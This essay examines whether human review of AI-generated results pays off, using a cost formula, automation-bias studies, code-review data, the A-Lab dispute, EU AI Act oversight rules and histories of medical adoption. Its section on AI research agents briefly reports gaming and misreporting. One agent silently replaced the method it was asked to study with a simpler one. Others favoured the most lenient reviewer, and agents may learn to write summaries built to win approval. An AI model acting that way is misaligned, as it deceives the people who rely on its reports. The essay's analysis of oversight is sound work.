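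Results with a Lean proof no longer need line-by-line refereeing, and machines now do much of the kind of formalising that occupied Hales's team for eleven years. However, OpenAI's repository still had Lean proofs for only about 42 percent of its main results when Infobae reported on it in late November. AI agents have also formalised about 7,654 pages of a standard reference work in geometry and algebra, according to UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*. Later proofs in those fields can build on its verified definitions and theorems.

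People now check the theorem's statement rather than the argument for it. This takes hours or days when the terms are familiar, and it protects everyone who relies on the theorem. People also have to maintain a proof after it passes. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) lists remaining jobs that include working out what a project has actually formalised and preserving trust from one version to the next.

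Understanding a proof has become the slowest step. AI could shorten the time Kogler spent repairing and rewriting, and OpenAI has promised better explanations in future releases. But AI cannot learn for a person, so some of those ten days would still be needed however clear the AI's explanation was. The Fields medallists are right that mathematics loses something if nobody spends that time. Meanwhile, people can use a theorem, and only those who want to teach its ideas or apply them to something new have to wait.

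## Does human review make decisions better?

Most fields have no automatic checker like Lean, so a person has to judge whether a candidate result is right. That person will catch some errors and reject some good work. Review is worthwhile only if the errors caught matter more than the good work lost and the time spent.

### When a check pays

In a hypothetical example, an AI system produces 1,000 results, and 10 percent are wrong. A reviewer catches 60 percent of the wrong ones and rejects 10 percent of the good ones. The review stops 60 errors and loses 90 good results, so it helps only if missing an error does more than 1.5 times as much harm as losing a good result.

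Suppose the AI improves until only 1 percent of its results are wrong, while the reviewer's accuracy stays the same. Review then stops 6 errors but loses 99 good results, so the threshold rises. For review to be worthwhile, an error must now do more than 16.5 times as much harm as losing a good result.

Reviewers also need paying, and results lose value while they wait. With those costs included, review pays if

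p × c × L > (1 − p) × f × V + k

where p is the share of results that are wrong, c the share of wrong results the reviewer catches, and f the share of good results the reviewer rejects. L is the loss from an error that gets through, V the value of a good result, and k the cost of reviewing one result, including the delay. The last column of the table sets k at 5 percent of V.

| Invented case (1,000 results) | Errors stopped | Good results lost | Break-even L/V, free review | Break-even L/V, with review cost |
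|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% wrong | 60 | 90 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 10% wrong, appeals rescue half of the rejected good results | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 1.6 |
| 1% wrong | 6 | 99 | 16.5 | 24.8 |
| 1% wrong, reviewer catches only 40% | 4 | 99 | 24.8 | 37.3 |

A drug with a fatal side effect easily exceeds the highest of these thresholds, while a failed reaction mixture that wastes a few drops of liquid falls below the lowest.

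The last row is there because reviewers probably get worse at catching errors as errors become rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the pictures did. As AI improves, its reviewers could therefore miss a larger share of its errors even if they try as hard as before.

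### People with AI, against either alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together on the same task. People did 0.64 standard deviations better with AI than without it. But the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone.

Whether people and AI did better together depended a lot on which was better alone. In an experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, AI alone 73 percent, and the combination 90 percent. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, AI alone 73 percent, and the combination 69 percent. A plausible explanation is that people who know birds also know when to overrule the AI, while people who can't recognise a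 fake review can't tell when the AI has misjudged it.

People tend to make an AI's decisions worse when they change them on tasks the AI does better than people. This is a problem for anyone who wants a person to approve those decisions, because doing a task better than people is the best reason to use AI for it. However, the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and most of them measured average performance. A reviewer who approves nearly everything and stops only a rare disaster could have little effect on the average and still be worth employing.

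### Automation bias in medical imaging

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed studies of computer systems that advise clinicians and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent compared with no advice.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how AI suggestions affect radiologists' judgement. They showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested categories for how suspicious each looked, and told them the suggestions came from an AI system. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct and 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong,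 the least experienced chose the right category 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 46 percent.

If a real system gave such suggestions and was wrong about 10 percent of 1,000 mammograms, the most experienced radiologists would correct about 46 of its 100 errors and spoil about 159 of its 900 correct answers. By the break-even formula, their review would do more good than harm if correcting an error mattered more than about 3.5 times as much as spoiling a correct answer. For the least experienced, the threshold would be about 9. Cancer screening may well meet both thresholds, because a missed tumour is much worse than an unnecessary follow-up. But the estimate is rough, because the most experienced group had only five radiologists and some of the "wrong" answers were in a category next to the correct one.

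People who work with AI can also lose the skill they need to check it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had started using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, and it covered only 1,443 patients. Still, a hospital that counts on its doctors to take over when the AI fails should make sure they keep practising without it.

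The best evidence in favour of human review comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI scored each image first, and then one radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. The AI group needed 44 percent fewer readings, yet radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the comparison group. In the formula's terms, the AI raised p for the images that received the most human attention.

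Mitchell and colleagues, who warn of approval fatigue, think supervising AI agents is harder than reading scans, because agents produce long streams of plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can follow. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on the approvals of tired people, which teaches the agents to write confident summaries that are easy to approve without scrutiny. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, and nobody has yet shown the whole loop at work.

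Their most useful proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches. This measures c, the reviewer's catch rate, directly, but a precise estimate requires many errors. A reviewer who catches 12 out of 20 could have a true catch rate between about 36 and 81 percent. They also suggest that reviewers write down their own view before seeing the AI's. That could help with a problem Green and Chen found in 2019, when they asked people to decide pretrial cases with an algorithm's risk score in front of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the participants anchored on the score and that, in some conditions, it widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

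### Code review when output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that let human review decline. It followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague usually reviews before it is merged. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer merged.

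The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with at least one reviewer comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. Meanwhile, the share covered by AI reviewers rose from 19 to 84 percent.

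For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. The number with a human comment rose from about 39 to 65, so people did not review less code in absolute terms. But the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

The share of changes that developers later reverted, the most obvious measure of harm, did not rise. Human reviewers may never have caught many of the faults that lead to a reversal, or the AI reviewers may now catch them. Some faults may also take longer to appear, or make the code harder to maintain without anyone reverting it. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. The result is still notable because the company had removed a person from a large share of its approvals. Since a bad change to a website is much easier to reverse than a bad dose of a drug, the result applies best to work that people can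 undo.

The company's target counted only merged pull requests, so it would not have revealed the change in reviewing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before any visible failure.

Other software projects show a similar pattern, though less clearly. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 percent of the pull requests that AI agents submitted to popular public projects, although maintainers may have read some without commenting. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code for AI research and found that people reviewed about 80 percent of changes that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when each contributor counts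 equally, which suggests that a few very active contributors account for it.

### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

The dispute over the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in California, shows how much depends on who checks the results. In November 2023 its team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. Robots mixed and heated powders and took X-ray measurements of the products. Software then decided from those measurements which compounds the robots had made.

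Within days Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, publicly questioned the analysis. He then re-examined the data with a group at Princeton. They concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. For about two thirds of the claimed successes, the main problem was that the predictions assumed each element has its own fixed places in the crystal, when similar elements often share places at random. The likely products were already known compounds with this kind of disorder. They also found many of the software's fits to the X-ray data unconvincing.

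Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied that a person could analyse the patterns better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. His reply is a fair defence of the robots, but it does little to support the claim that the materials were new.

*Nature*'s referees could have stopped the paper but let it through, and Palgrave, who had no say in that decision, found the problem. He had the right specialist knowledge, and perhaps also more reason to look at individual X-ray patterns than a referee who had to assess a whole robotic system. The laboratory's own check was weak because it compared the X-ray data with the predicted structures, so it was likely to repeat any mistake in the predictions. If a specialist needed half a day per compound, checking all 41 would have taken about 20 working days, which is slightly longer than it took to make them but worthwhile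 given how many of the claims were doubtful.

### Where scientific judgement still adds most

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model and further credit for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading conference. They gave them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

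*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, reports that two agents did all the engineering without help and proposed research directions that experts found impressive. But they tested those ideas on small or synthetic datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and never fundamentally changed course after that. Both spent less than half of their $3,000.

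The agents had AI tools review their drafts dozens of times, and those reviews raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents responded by adding caveats and gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool. A person who only approved or rejected the finished papers would therefore have added little to the AI reviewer's feedback. It might have helped a great deal if someone had checked in after ten hours and told the agents to try their best idea on proper data, although the study did not test this.

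The study covers only two papers, and both graders knew they were reading AI-written work. The graders also co-authored the study, as did Kapoor and Narayanan, whose forecast of slow change the result supports. A second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has its own test called InnovationEval. Owen (2026) reports in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that, based on early evidence from the test, AI cannot yet automate AI R&D.

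Earlier attempts show what a reviewer should look for in the raw results. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had AI agents try to turn four machine learning ideas into papers, and three of the attempts failed. In one attempt, the training run kept hitting time limits, so the agent replaced the method it was supposed to study with a simpler one. Agents also kept testing a hypothesis when the system they were comparing against performed 95 percent below its published level, which made the comparison meaningless. A conference for AI-written research accepted the paper from the fourth idea, but only after a person had noticed that some of the output was garbage. These agents used models from 2025, so the errors may be rarer now.

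AI does much better when the target is a number. Researchers at Anthropic had agents look for training methods to correct specific bad behaviours in AI models. The Indian Express' *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds* reports that the best AI method beat what experienced researchers had proposed, within six hours on average. Running the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, the model whose papers Kirgis and colleagues' graders rejected. The difference probably lies in the task, since an agent with a benchmark can see at once whether an idea has worked, while in open-ended research somebody has to decide what counts as working.

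Human judgement therefore seems to add most in choosing a question, recognising a dead end, and deciding whether an experiment tests what it is supposed to. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and wrote five complete papers, which AI reviewers rated low on novelty and generality. The Prime Intellect team also reports that none of its agents' research runs produced a fundamentally new method, though models differed greatly in how well they chose and interpreted experiments.

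Machines may be catching up fastest on the last of the three. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes in his newsletter a test in which an agent had to measure a material's properties using a simulator that might be wrong. When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. In a plasma physics project described in *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (Zhu and Wu, 2026), an AI reviewer blocked another agent from drawing a conclusion until it had run a finer simulation. Zhu and Wu still want people to choose which conjectures deserve the computing time. The newest models also still fall short on ordinary work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it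 expects of an employee (*Our latest work*).

### What European law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help diagnose patients or select job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, override or ignore its output, and stop it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

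Article 14 does not usually require a person to approve each output. For most systems, a supervisor who can step in is enough, so the article need not add much delay. The main exception is identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The Act exempts AI built solely for scientific research, so most automated research falls outside it. It also exempts work on new AI products before they go on sale, except for tests in real-world conditions. A laboratory can therefore let AI choose its next alloy without appointing an overseer under Article 14. The research exemption does not cover a general chatbot, which was not built solely for research, but a laboratory using one to choose alloys still needs no overseer because the Act does not list that use as high-risk. If a hospital later uses a research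 model to diagnose patients, the duties apply.

Critics doubt that such duties achieve much. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) reviews the argument that a human overseer can create an illusion of control and let organisations shift blame for a failure from a system's designers to the overseer. Somebody may still have to answer for the outcome, as DeBardeleben argues, but that person should have had the power to change it.

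Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough information to know when to do so, the self-control to stay attentive, and the intention to do the job well. Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals directly with power and information. Its only requirement on attention is that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, and it doesn't limit how many decisions one person may supervise in an hour.

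A fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018 shows how human oversight can fail. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and brake if necessary, had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. They listed the driver's inattention first among the causes, but also faulted Uber for doing too little to counter the complacency that sets in when a machine usually works. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but not the company.

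## How earlier medical advances were adopted

A correct review helps patients only once doctors act on it. People who think doctors act too slowly often cite a shaky estimate that research takes an average of 17 years to reach clinical practice. At that pace, a discovery made with AI in 2026 would reach patients in 2043. But doctors have also quickly adopted some treatments that killed patients.

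### Where the 17 years come from

*The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on these delays. The best-known estimate comes from Balas and Boren (2000), who added the durations that different studies had reported for different stages. One of those studies gave a range of 6 to 13 years for a single stage, so the total becomes 17 to 23 years when the full range is included.

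Two other studies also found a figure of 17 years, but they measured different things. One traced advances in newborn care back through four generations of cited papers, and the other gave 17 years as the upper limit for getting a drug from discovery to market. Morris and colleagues suspect that the figures agree partly because longer delays are hard to trace through citation records. Only one of the studies they reviewed followed research through to its use in practice.

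An average also can't show whether the wait was useful. After the evidence supported clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks, experts took six years to recommend them as standard treatment. Meanwhile, doctors routinely gave heart attack patients lidocaine for 25 years with no evidence that it worked.

Shorter delays could still be worth a lot. British cardiovascular research returned about 9 percent a year in better health, assuming a 17-year delay. The return would be 13 percent with a 10-year delay and 6 percent with a 25-year delay. The calculation assumes that the same benefits arrive sooner, which would not be true if time were saved by skipping a trial that would have exposed a harmful drug.

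### Anaesthesia and antisepsis

In October 1846 William Morton, a Boston dentist, used ether to keep a patient from feeling the removal of a tumour. Gawande recounts in *Slow Ideas* (2013) that doctors around the world were using anaesthesia within eight months, and almost every American and British hospital was using it within seven years. The main delay arose because Morton wanted a patent and would not say what the gas was, so the Boston hospital refused to use it in major operations until he told them.

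In 1867, Joseph Lister published his method for preventing infection. He had read Louis Pasteur's evidence that microorganisms cause fermentation and decay, and suspected that they also infected wounds. He tried carbolic acid because the city of Carlisle used it on sewage. Of his amputation patients, 16 of 35 died before he introduced the acid and 6 of 40 died afterwards. Yet surgeons took more than twenty years to make such precautions routine.

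No regulator held up anaesthesia or antisepsis, so the difference in how fast they spread came from how readily surgeons changed their habits. Gawande gives two reasons why surgeons adopted anaesthesia faster. Pain was visible and immediate, whereas germs were invisible and infections appeared days after the operation. Anaesthesia also made the surgeon's work easier, because patients no longer screamed and struggled, while the carbolic acid used for antisepsis burned the surgeon's hands and added tedious steps.

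Some of the doubt about Lister was reasonable. His comparison was small and had no control group, other surgeons got good results with soap and water, and Lister later gave up spraying carbolic acid into the air. But if his figures were typical, about 31 more patients died in every 100 amputations under the old methods, a far greater harm than the sore hands those methods avoided.

Anaesthesia spread before doctors knew how to give it safely. In January 1848 Hannah Greener, a healthy 15-year-old, died under chloroform while a doctor was removing her toenail.

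### The bacterium behind stomach ulcers

In 1983 two Australian doctors, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, reported curved bacteria in inflamed stomachs. The following year they described finding the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in 58 of the 100 patients they examined, including almost everyone with an ulcer. Most specialists blamed ulcers on acid and stress, and doubted that bacteria could thrive in the stomach. They also had drugs that healed ulcers by reducing acid. The ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking the drugs, which helped make these drugs some of the best-selling in the world.

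The specialists at first had good reasons to doubt that the bacterium caused ulcers. Many people carried it without having an ulcer, and it might have been settling in damaged stomachs rather than causing the damage. Marshall drank a culture of it in 1984 and developed inflammation, but not an ulcer. A trial with 100 patients provided much better evidence in 1988. Ulcers returned within a year in 21 percent of the patients who had got rid of the bacterium and in 84 percent of those who still had it.

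An expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients in February 1994, eleven years after the first report. About five of those years went into finding out whether killing the bacterium prevented ulcers. Tracking relapses for a year can't be shortened much, but the next six years are harder to justify. Other researchers needed to repeat the result, and the early drug combinations were unpleasant to take. But the antibiotics were also old and cheap, so no company stood to earn as much from curing ulcers as from treating them indefinitely. Based on the trial's figures, every 100 patients who kept the infection had about 63 avoidable relapses a year, although some could have prevented a relapse by staying on acid-reducing drugs.

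### Thalidomide and Frances Kelsey

In September 1960 the FDA asked Frances Kelsey, who had worked there for a month, to review a sedative called thalidomide. Doctors in more than 20 countries were already prescribing it, often for morning sickness. Under a 1938 law, the company could start selling the drug unless the agency objected within 60 days.

Kelsey found anecdotes where she expected clinical data in the William S. Merrell company's application for thalidomide, and she objected four times, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. A Merrell executive telephoned, wrote, visited and complained to her boss. In February 1961, a British doctor's report of nerve damage in patients taking the drug led her to ask for proof that it was safe for a fetus. Merrell proposed a warning label instead. Late that year, doctors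 in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or malformed limbs, and Merrell withdrew its application.

About 8,000 babies harmed by thalidomide were born worldwide. The FDA found 17 cases in the United States, 10 of them linked to thalidomide that Merrell had given to 1,267 doctors for "investigation". *Orphans in the Market* explains that before 1962 a company could give an unapproved drug to any qualified investigator if the label said it was for investigational use. Most of the known American harm therefore came from investigational supplies, which Kelsey's review did not cover.

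The Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* argues that the FDA would probably have approved thalidomide eventually, and cites two drug researchers who think the animal tests required after 1962 would have missed the danger. They may be right, since rats are much less sensitive to the drug than people are. In that case, Kelsey's 14 months of questions protected Americans mainly by giving evidence time to arrive from countries that had already allowed the drug. This is an awkward argument for caution because it depends on patients elsewhere taking the risk. But Kelsey also asked the right question before anyone had reported the birth defects, and the company could not answer it.

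### The drugs that the 1962 law delayed

In October 1962 Congress required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a new drug. Previously, they could sell one if the agency did not object. The law also gave the agency control over trials and required companies to prove that their drugs worked. The requirement for proof came from Senator Estes Kefauver's earlier hearings about companies charging high prices for drugs of doubtful value. It had little to do with thalidomide, which Kelsey had kept off the US market on safety grounds.

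Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new drug compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, but 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. The number had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, so he had to estimate what would have happened without it. He fitted a model to 15 years of earlier data, using the size of the markets for prescriptions and doctors' services and the number of compounds already available. The model predicted about 41 new compounds a year, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the law. He estimated that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, with a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

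Fifteen data points are a weak basis for predicting the next eight years, and a comparison with Britain is better evidence. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new compounds as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. Britain had also tightened its safety checks after thalidomide but did not yet require proof that drugs worked, so the American requirement for such proof is a likely cause of the relative decline.

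Peltzman is less convincing when he claims that the law held back good and bad drugs alike, as an arbitrary quota would have. He looked up the American Medical Association's opinion of drugs introduced before and after the law. Eight of the 80 earlier drugs lacked good evidence that they worked, compared with two of the 94 later ones. When he also counted drugs that were no better than cheaper alternatives, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and he concluded that the share of ineffective drugs had not demonstrably fallen. The numbers are too small to prove an improvement, but they give little support to the idea that the law acted like a quota.

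People still use his figures to argue about the law, and sometimes overstate what he found. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, a 2026 article, cites the 1973 paper as finding that the law had not measurably improved drug safety. But Peltzman says in that paper that the effects on safety "are not treated here". His estimate of the law's net cost therefore leaves out any benefit from preventing another thalidomide disaster.

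Delays in approving drugs have harmed patients. The FDA approved none of the new blood pressure drugs that reached British patients between 1963 and 1973, according to the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*. Untreated high blood pressure causes strokes, so some Americans probably died waiting. Hurrying regulators can also do harm. A 1992 law gave the FDA deadlines, and Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were up to seven times more likely to need the agency's most serious safety warning later, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). They found no sign that these drugs had been riskier to begin with.

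### Heart-rhythm drugs that raised deaths

The same Cato Institute article criticized the FDA for approving only two drugs for irregular heartbeats between 1962 and 1975. The agency approved more in the 1980s, and two of them turned out to kill patients.

People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. The FDA had accepted a reduction in extra beats as a surrogate endpoint. In *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, Leefmann (2021) retells philosopher Bennett Holman's account of how that happened. The FDA and drug companies organised a conference on what evidence to require. The cardiologist who led it had company support and, in Holman's account, blocked critical discussion of the surrogate. Even Bernard Lown,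 a prominent supporter of the link between extra beats and sudden death, thought only a minority of patients needed treatment.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987. Researchers first confirmed that a drug suppressed each patient's extra heartbeats, the surrogate measure, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. In April 1989 they stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients taking them were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991). The drugs caused about one additional death for every 21 patients treated.

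Such a large difference is easy to detect. The sample-size rule used earlier for fractures gives about 380 patients per group:

16 × 0.059 × 0.941 / 0.048² ≈ 380

A trial of fewer than 800 heart attack patients could therefore have shown the harm before doctors began prescribing the drugs widely. Companies would have planned a larger trial, because they expected a benefit and it would probably have been smaller than the harm. Even so, ten months of follow-up would have been a short delay given the damage the drugs did.

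*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors then applied the warning too broadly, to heart conditions the trial had not studied. Some of those patients may have gone without a drug that would have helped them.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

The FDA approved the first software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998. Few clinics used this computer-aided detection (CAD) until Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying extra for it. AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study* reports that use then rose from 3.6 percent in 2001 to 60.5 percent in 2006. In AuntMinnie's *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, the statistician Donald Berry gives other reasons for its adoption: manufacturers built the software into digital equipment, its marks reassured radiologists, and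 relying on them might help in a malpractice case.

Early evidence for the software was promising but also showed an increase in false alarms. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a test in which 19 radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms with and without the software. They found 42 percent of the cancers with it and 32 percent without it, but they also recalled 24 percent of the women without cancer, up from 17 percent. At those rates, if 1,000 women were screened and five had cancer, the software would help radiologists find an average of 0.5 more cancers and lead them to recall about 70 more healthy women. Real screening differs from this test, which used cancers that an earlier screening had missed.

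*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read with computer-aided detection software and 130,000 read without it, all between 2003 and 2009. The software did not improve accuracy. Among radiologists who read mammograms both with and without it, the odds of catching a cancer were 47 percent lower with the software, with a plausible range of 3 to 71 percent. Radiologists may have looked less carefully where the software had marked nothing, but the study does not establish why the odds were lower.

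Joshua Fenton and his colleagues reported in 2007 that the software increased false alarms without clearly finding more cancers. But 92 percent of American imaging facilities were using it by 2016, according to UCLA Health's *Jonsson Comprehensive Cancer Center researcher urges caution*. Medicare stopped paying extra for it in 2018, after 17 years, by which time the software was adding more than $400 million a year to health costs. The AI in the Swedish MASAI trial did much better, which researchers established by testing it in actual screening.

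### AIDS and accelerated approval

AIDS patients in the 1980s were dying before the FDA could approve drugs for them. Activists protested the delays at the agency's headquarters in October 1988, according to Econlib's history of the dispute. In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval, which allows a company to sell a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit.

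For HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, the change worked well once researchers had a good surrogate. An early surrogate, the count of certain immune cells, had been unreliable. In the Concorde trial, giving the drug AZT to infected people before they had symptoms raised their cell counts but did not improve their survival over three years. The amount of virus in the blood proved a better guide. In March 1996 the FDA took 42 days to approve indinavir, one of the drugs that made combination treatment effective. The American death rate from HIV fell by 47 percent between 1996 and 1997.

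Companies now use the pathway mostly for cancer drugs, where the results are more mixed. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated what Medicare patients gained between 2012 and 2022 from getting drugs before full approval. It counted 90 uses of cancer drugs and about 179,000 patients.

| What happened to the drug later | Share of patients who received such a drug early |
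|---|---|
| The FDA gave it full approval for that use | 79.9% |
| It left the market for that use | 17.0% |
| It still had only accelerated approval | 3.1% |
| A trial showed that it extended life (overlaps with the other rows) | 45.3% |

Many more drugs receive full approval than are shown to lengthen life, partly because the FDA often accepts another surrogate as confirmation. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* found that for 23 of 38 drugs, every confirmatory trial used surrogates. Of 102 confirmatory trials in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, 34 showed a change in survival. A drug can still be worthwhile if it makes patients feel better, but only 35 of the 102 trials reported on quality of life, and 14 of those 35 found a significant effect.

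Early access still added about 76,000 years of life, or roughly five months per patient. Three approvals, for one melanoma treatment and two lung cancer treatments, produced 68 percent of that gain. For each year of life gained, Medicare spent an additional $26,000 on melanoma treatments and $4.5 million on breast cancer treatments. These results fit Amodei's argument that very effective drugs should have a faster route, but the FDA had to approve many weaker drugs to get those three treatments to patients early.

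The main fault of accelerated approval is that companies have little reason to hurry the confirmatory trial once they can sell the drug. Nearly half of the uses that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because it removed protein deposits from the brain, although it was unclear whether patients' memory benefited. Herder (2023), in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, argues that the problem extends beyond one drug and calls for structural reform of the FDA. Since the end of 2022 the agency has been able to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, which preserves early access and reduces the incentive to delay.

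### What made adoption fast

| Advance | What doctors could see quickly | Effect on their work | Spread | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia | A patient without pain | Made surgery easier | Almost all US and British hospitals in 7 years | Large benefit |
| Antisepsis | Nothing for days | Sore hands and more steps | More than 20 years | Large benefit |
| Antibiotics for ulcers | Healing, as with older drugs | Replaced a familiar treatment | 11 years to official US advice | Large benefit |
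| Heart-rhythm drugs | Fewer extra beats | Gave them something to prescribe | Widely prescribed before the trial's results | More deaths |
| CAD | Marks on the image | A fee and reassurance | From 3.6% to 60.5% in 5 years | No gain in accuracy |

Doctors quickly adopted the treatments that produced a visible effect and suited the people using them. The visible effect of anaesthesia was the benefit itself, but the heart-rhythm drugs and the mammography software produced only a misleading sign of benefit. The speed of adoption is therefore poor evidence of whether a treatment works.

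AI-generated results could follow any of these patterns. An AI-designed pill that quickly relieves an obvious symptom should spread easily once approved, because doctors already know how to prescribe pills. A new use that AI finds for a cheap old drug would have the same problem as antibiotics for ulcers, since no company would earn much by paying for the trial or persuading doctors. Diagnostic software most resembles CAD. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model before outsiders published a check of it. AI may also make it easier to find measurements that seem to predict a disease, giving regulators more surrogates to choose from and more chances to repeat the mistake made with heart-rhythm drugs.

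These cases are a selected sample, though, since people remember Lister's critics because he was right. Gastric freezing is less well remembered. In the 1960s, doctors cooled the stomachs of thousands of ulcer patients before a trial showed that the treatment worked no better than a sham procedure. Surgeons who had refused to buy the machine were also slow adopters, and the trial supported their decision. Cognition and Culture's *The spread of medical innovations* makes a similar point by comparing Gawande's examples with a review of ten years of articles in a leading medical journal. Of 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 found it no better than what it had replaced, or worse. That share is not typical of all medicine either, because researchers tend to test practices they already doubt.

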